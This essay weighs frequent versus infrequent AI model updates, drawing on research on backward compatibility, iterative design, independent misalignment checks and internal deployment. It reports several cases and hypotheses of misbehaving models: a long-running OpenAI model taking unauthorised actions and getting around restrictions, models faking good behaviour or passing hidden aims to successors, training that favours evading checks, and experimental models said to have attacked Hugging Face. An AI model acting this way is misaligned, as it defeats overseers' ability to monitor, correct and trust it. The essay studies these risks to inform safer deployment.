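An update can do harm even if the new version is more accurate. People who use a tool every day learn when to trust it, and that knowledge goes out of date if the tool starts making different mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them.

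The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective. For each object, players could accept an AI program's recommendation or work out the answer themselves. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer earned nothing. The program was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To make money, players had to learn which objects the program got wrong, such as blue squares.

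Halfway through, the program's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for some players. They did better than before if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they did worse than players whose program had stayed at 80%.

The payoffs show how this can happen. A player who knows all the old version's mistakes accepts only its correct answers and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, the new version makes all its mistakes on objects where the player has learned to trust it. Out of 100 objects, the player still accepts 80 recommendations, but only 65 are now right, so average earnings fall to 0.2 cents. Earnings rise to 3.4 cents once the player has learned which objects the new version gets wrong.

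The better program is therefore worth only 0.2 cents more per object, while each object the player sorts using out-of-date knowledge costs 3 cents. If the player needs 20 objects to learn the new pattern of mistakes, it takes another 300 to make up the loss. Another update that changed the pattern before then would put the player further behind.

This is a serious argument against frequent updates because the research on negative flips found that small changes to a model do not reliably cause fewer new mistakes than large ones. A rollback also changes which mistakes the model makes, so anyone who has adapted to the new version has to relearn the old one.

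The harm is probably smaller for a general assistant than it was in the game. The game's players saw every mistake immediately, and the mistakes followed a simple rule. Few ChatGPT users can know so precisely where it fails, so an update makes less of their knowledge out of date. But they may take longer to notice that it now makes different mistakes. The problem is likely to be worst in specialised work, where people check the same kind of answer every day.

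Bansal and colleagues also retrained programs on real data. One program for predicting deaths in hospital became better overall after training on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but it was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old version had got right.

### Failures that nobody sees

A developer can withdraw a bad update only if someone notices that it is bad. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, considers what happens when nobody notices. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth expects humanity to survive if this process works for AI alignment. He reasons that if AI does kill everyone, the process has probably failed, so researchers trying to prevent extinction should study how it could fail.

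The process works only if people can see its failures and survive them. A sudden jump in ability could leave developers with only one chance to get a system right, and a model that deliberately hid its aims could pass every test. Wentworth focuses more on ordinary ways to miss a problem, such as the one with leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory trial would not have revealed that it harmed people's brains. That took decades of exposure across a huge number of people.

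An assistant might gradually make people worse at judging evidence, and giving it to 1% of users for a month would not reveal this. If the effect took two years to appear and the developer updated the model monthly, 24 versions might have contributed to it, and there might be no harmless version to restore. A developer that released two versions a year would have only four to investigate, but its users would have suffered the same harm.

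Fixing faults can also make the remaining ones harder to find. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers still have the same problems. He thinks training a model on people's ratings has the same effect, because it removes the faults raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. A developer that repeatedly trains away whatever its tests find may eventually have a model with no visible faults but the same underlying problem.

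Wentworth's argument is about what researchers should work on, and it doesn't show how likely such failures are. Many faults in ordinary updates are visible and survivable, and he accepts that trial and error works for those. Developers can also detect some hidden faults by measuring them, as OpenAI could have done with sycophancy. His objection is strongest for the most capable systems, where the first failure noticed might be too large to reverse.

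### Several chances to catch a fault

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees that trial and error can fail but expects developers to depend on it anyway. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he argues that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough to do without trial and error before AI systems reach the level of human experts. He proposes that developers build about half a dozen largely independent ways to detect a misaligned model, so that if one misses the problem, another might still catch it.

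Under this plan, a developer examines the model several times during post-training. It might study the model's internal activity, read its reasoning and try to provoke bad behaviour. If it finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, such as a badly designed reward. It then goes back to a point in training before the problem arose, changes the training and tries again. Monitoring after release gives it more chances to catch faults. Bowman's answer to the problem of hidden symptoms is to look for the cause, which takes more work than returning users to last month's version.

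The checks have to be independent because several tests that miss the same faults are little better than one. Suppose alignment is very difficult and only ten of every 1,000 training attempts produce a sound model. A single test that catches 90% of faulty models will pass the ten sound ones and 99 faulty ones, so a model that passes is still about 91% likely to be faulty. If six such tests miss faults independently, only one faulty model in a million passes them all, so a model that passes all six is almost certainly sound. But if 1% of faulty models have a feature that gets them past all six tests, about ten faulty models pass alongside the ten sound ones.

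Bowman acknowledges that each time a developer retrains a model because it failed a check, the process slightly favours models that can evade that check. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might be able to do this thousands of times, while one with only two or three checks might get into trouble after a handful. A developer that updates its model every month may retrain this way more often than one that releases twice a year, so it has more reason to keep some checks in reserve.

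Bowman also designed the plan for systems at about the level of human experts, and he expects its main assumptions to start failing when models become much better than people at reasoning. Such a model might get around the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. He hopes that earlier systems will by then have helped researchers find better methods. The plan therefore only partly answers Wentworth, and it depends on developers recognising when their models have become too capable for it.

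### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes trial and error with a more capable model, which could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The company gave some of its staff monitored access. The model sometimes took unauthorised actions and got around restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures, and some were hard to spot because each step looked acceptable by itself.

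OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. OpenAI then reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

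OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It is good evidence for limiting exposure, because few people had the model and OpenAI was monitoring it and could pause access before going further. It is much weaker evidence for small steps between models, because this model was markedly more persistent than its predecessors. If OpenAI had released several models that could each work a little longer than the last, it might have seen milder versions of these failures sooner, but the account includes no such comparison.

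OpenAI tested the new safeguards on situations it already knew were a problem, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar failure. The company says that improving the model's results on the new tests made it safer in real use. This is some evidence that the training fixed more than the visible symptoms, but OpenAI gives no figures.

### The gap between internal and public models

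Restricting a model to a company's own staff has its own risks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about the end of June 2026 by a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that developers should not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Its main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since 24 February but had not released to the public four months later.

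The argument concerns AI systems that can do AI research. A company might use such a system to build a more capable one, then use that one to build the next. If the first system has harmful aims and does the research without close supervision, it may pass those aims on to its successors. Testing a later model just before public release may then be too late, because the model might be able to fake good behaviour and the company would be under competitive pressure to release it. A long delay before release also leaves the public, governments and outside researchers with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and concentrates the most capable systems in a few hands.

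The author takes two objections to public release especially seriously. The first is that it could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The author thinks delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is probably harmful after that because society will be less prepared. The second is that public release could speed up AI research. Rival companies can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers, which brings more powerful systems sooner and reduces the leader's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Delaying public release might also make it politically easier to delay internal use later.

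The author holds these views tentatively, and much depends on how soon AI can do research without people. If that is far off, internal use is less dangerous and the ordinary reasons for testing before release matter more. The misuse objection is also stronger for irreversible harms, since withdrawing a model does not take back instructions it has already given someone.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't follow that developers should update public models more often, because the gap between a company's internal and public models also depends on how long the company holds each release back. Suppose the internal model improves steadily. If the company releases a new public version every month but holds each one back for four months of testing, the public model is always four to five months behind. If it releases only twice a year but without delay, the public model is zero to six months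 behind, or three on average. Monthly updates that only make answers warmer or shorter don't reduce the gap at all.

Frequent internal use also needs its own safeguards. If 1,000 employees use a faulty model for 30 days, exposure is 30,000 user-days, a tiny fraction of the exposure from one bad day on ChatGPT, but that figure doesn't include harm to outsiders. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over experimental models that had reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of testing the models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had worked thoroughly and openly to correct the behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem that all the leading laboratories face.

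The AI Futures post raises the concern that making companies liable for harm would delay public releases without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. California's suit challenges that assumption, and if it succeeds, companies will have a legal reason to be careful with internal models too.

The author would prefer companies to release models publicly before using them for AI research, partly because the first uses would then have lower stakes. An internal model may write training code or choose data for its successor, and withdrawing the model does not undo that work. The company would have to find and check all of it, and there would be more to check the longer the model had been in use.
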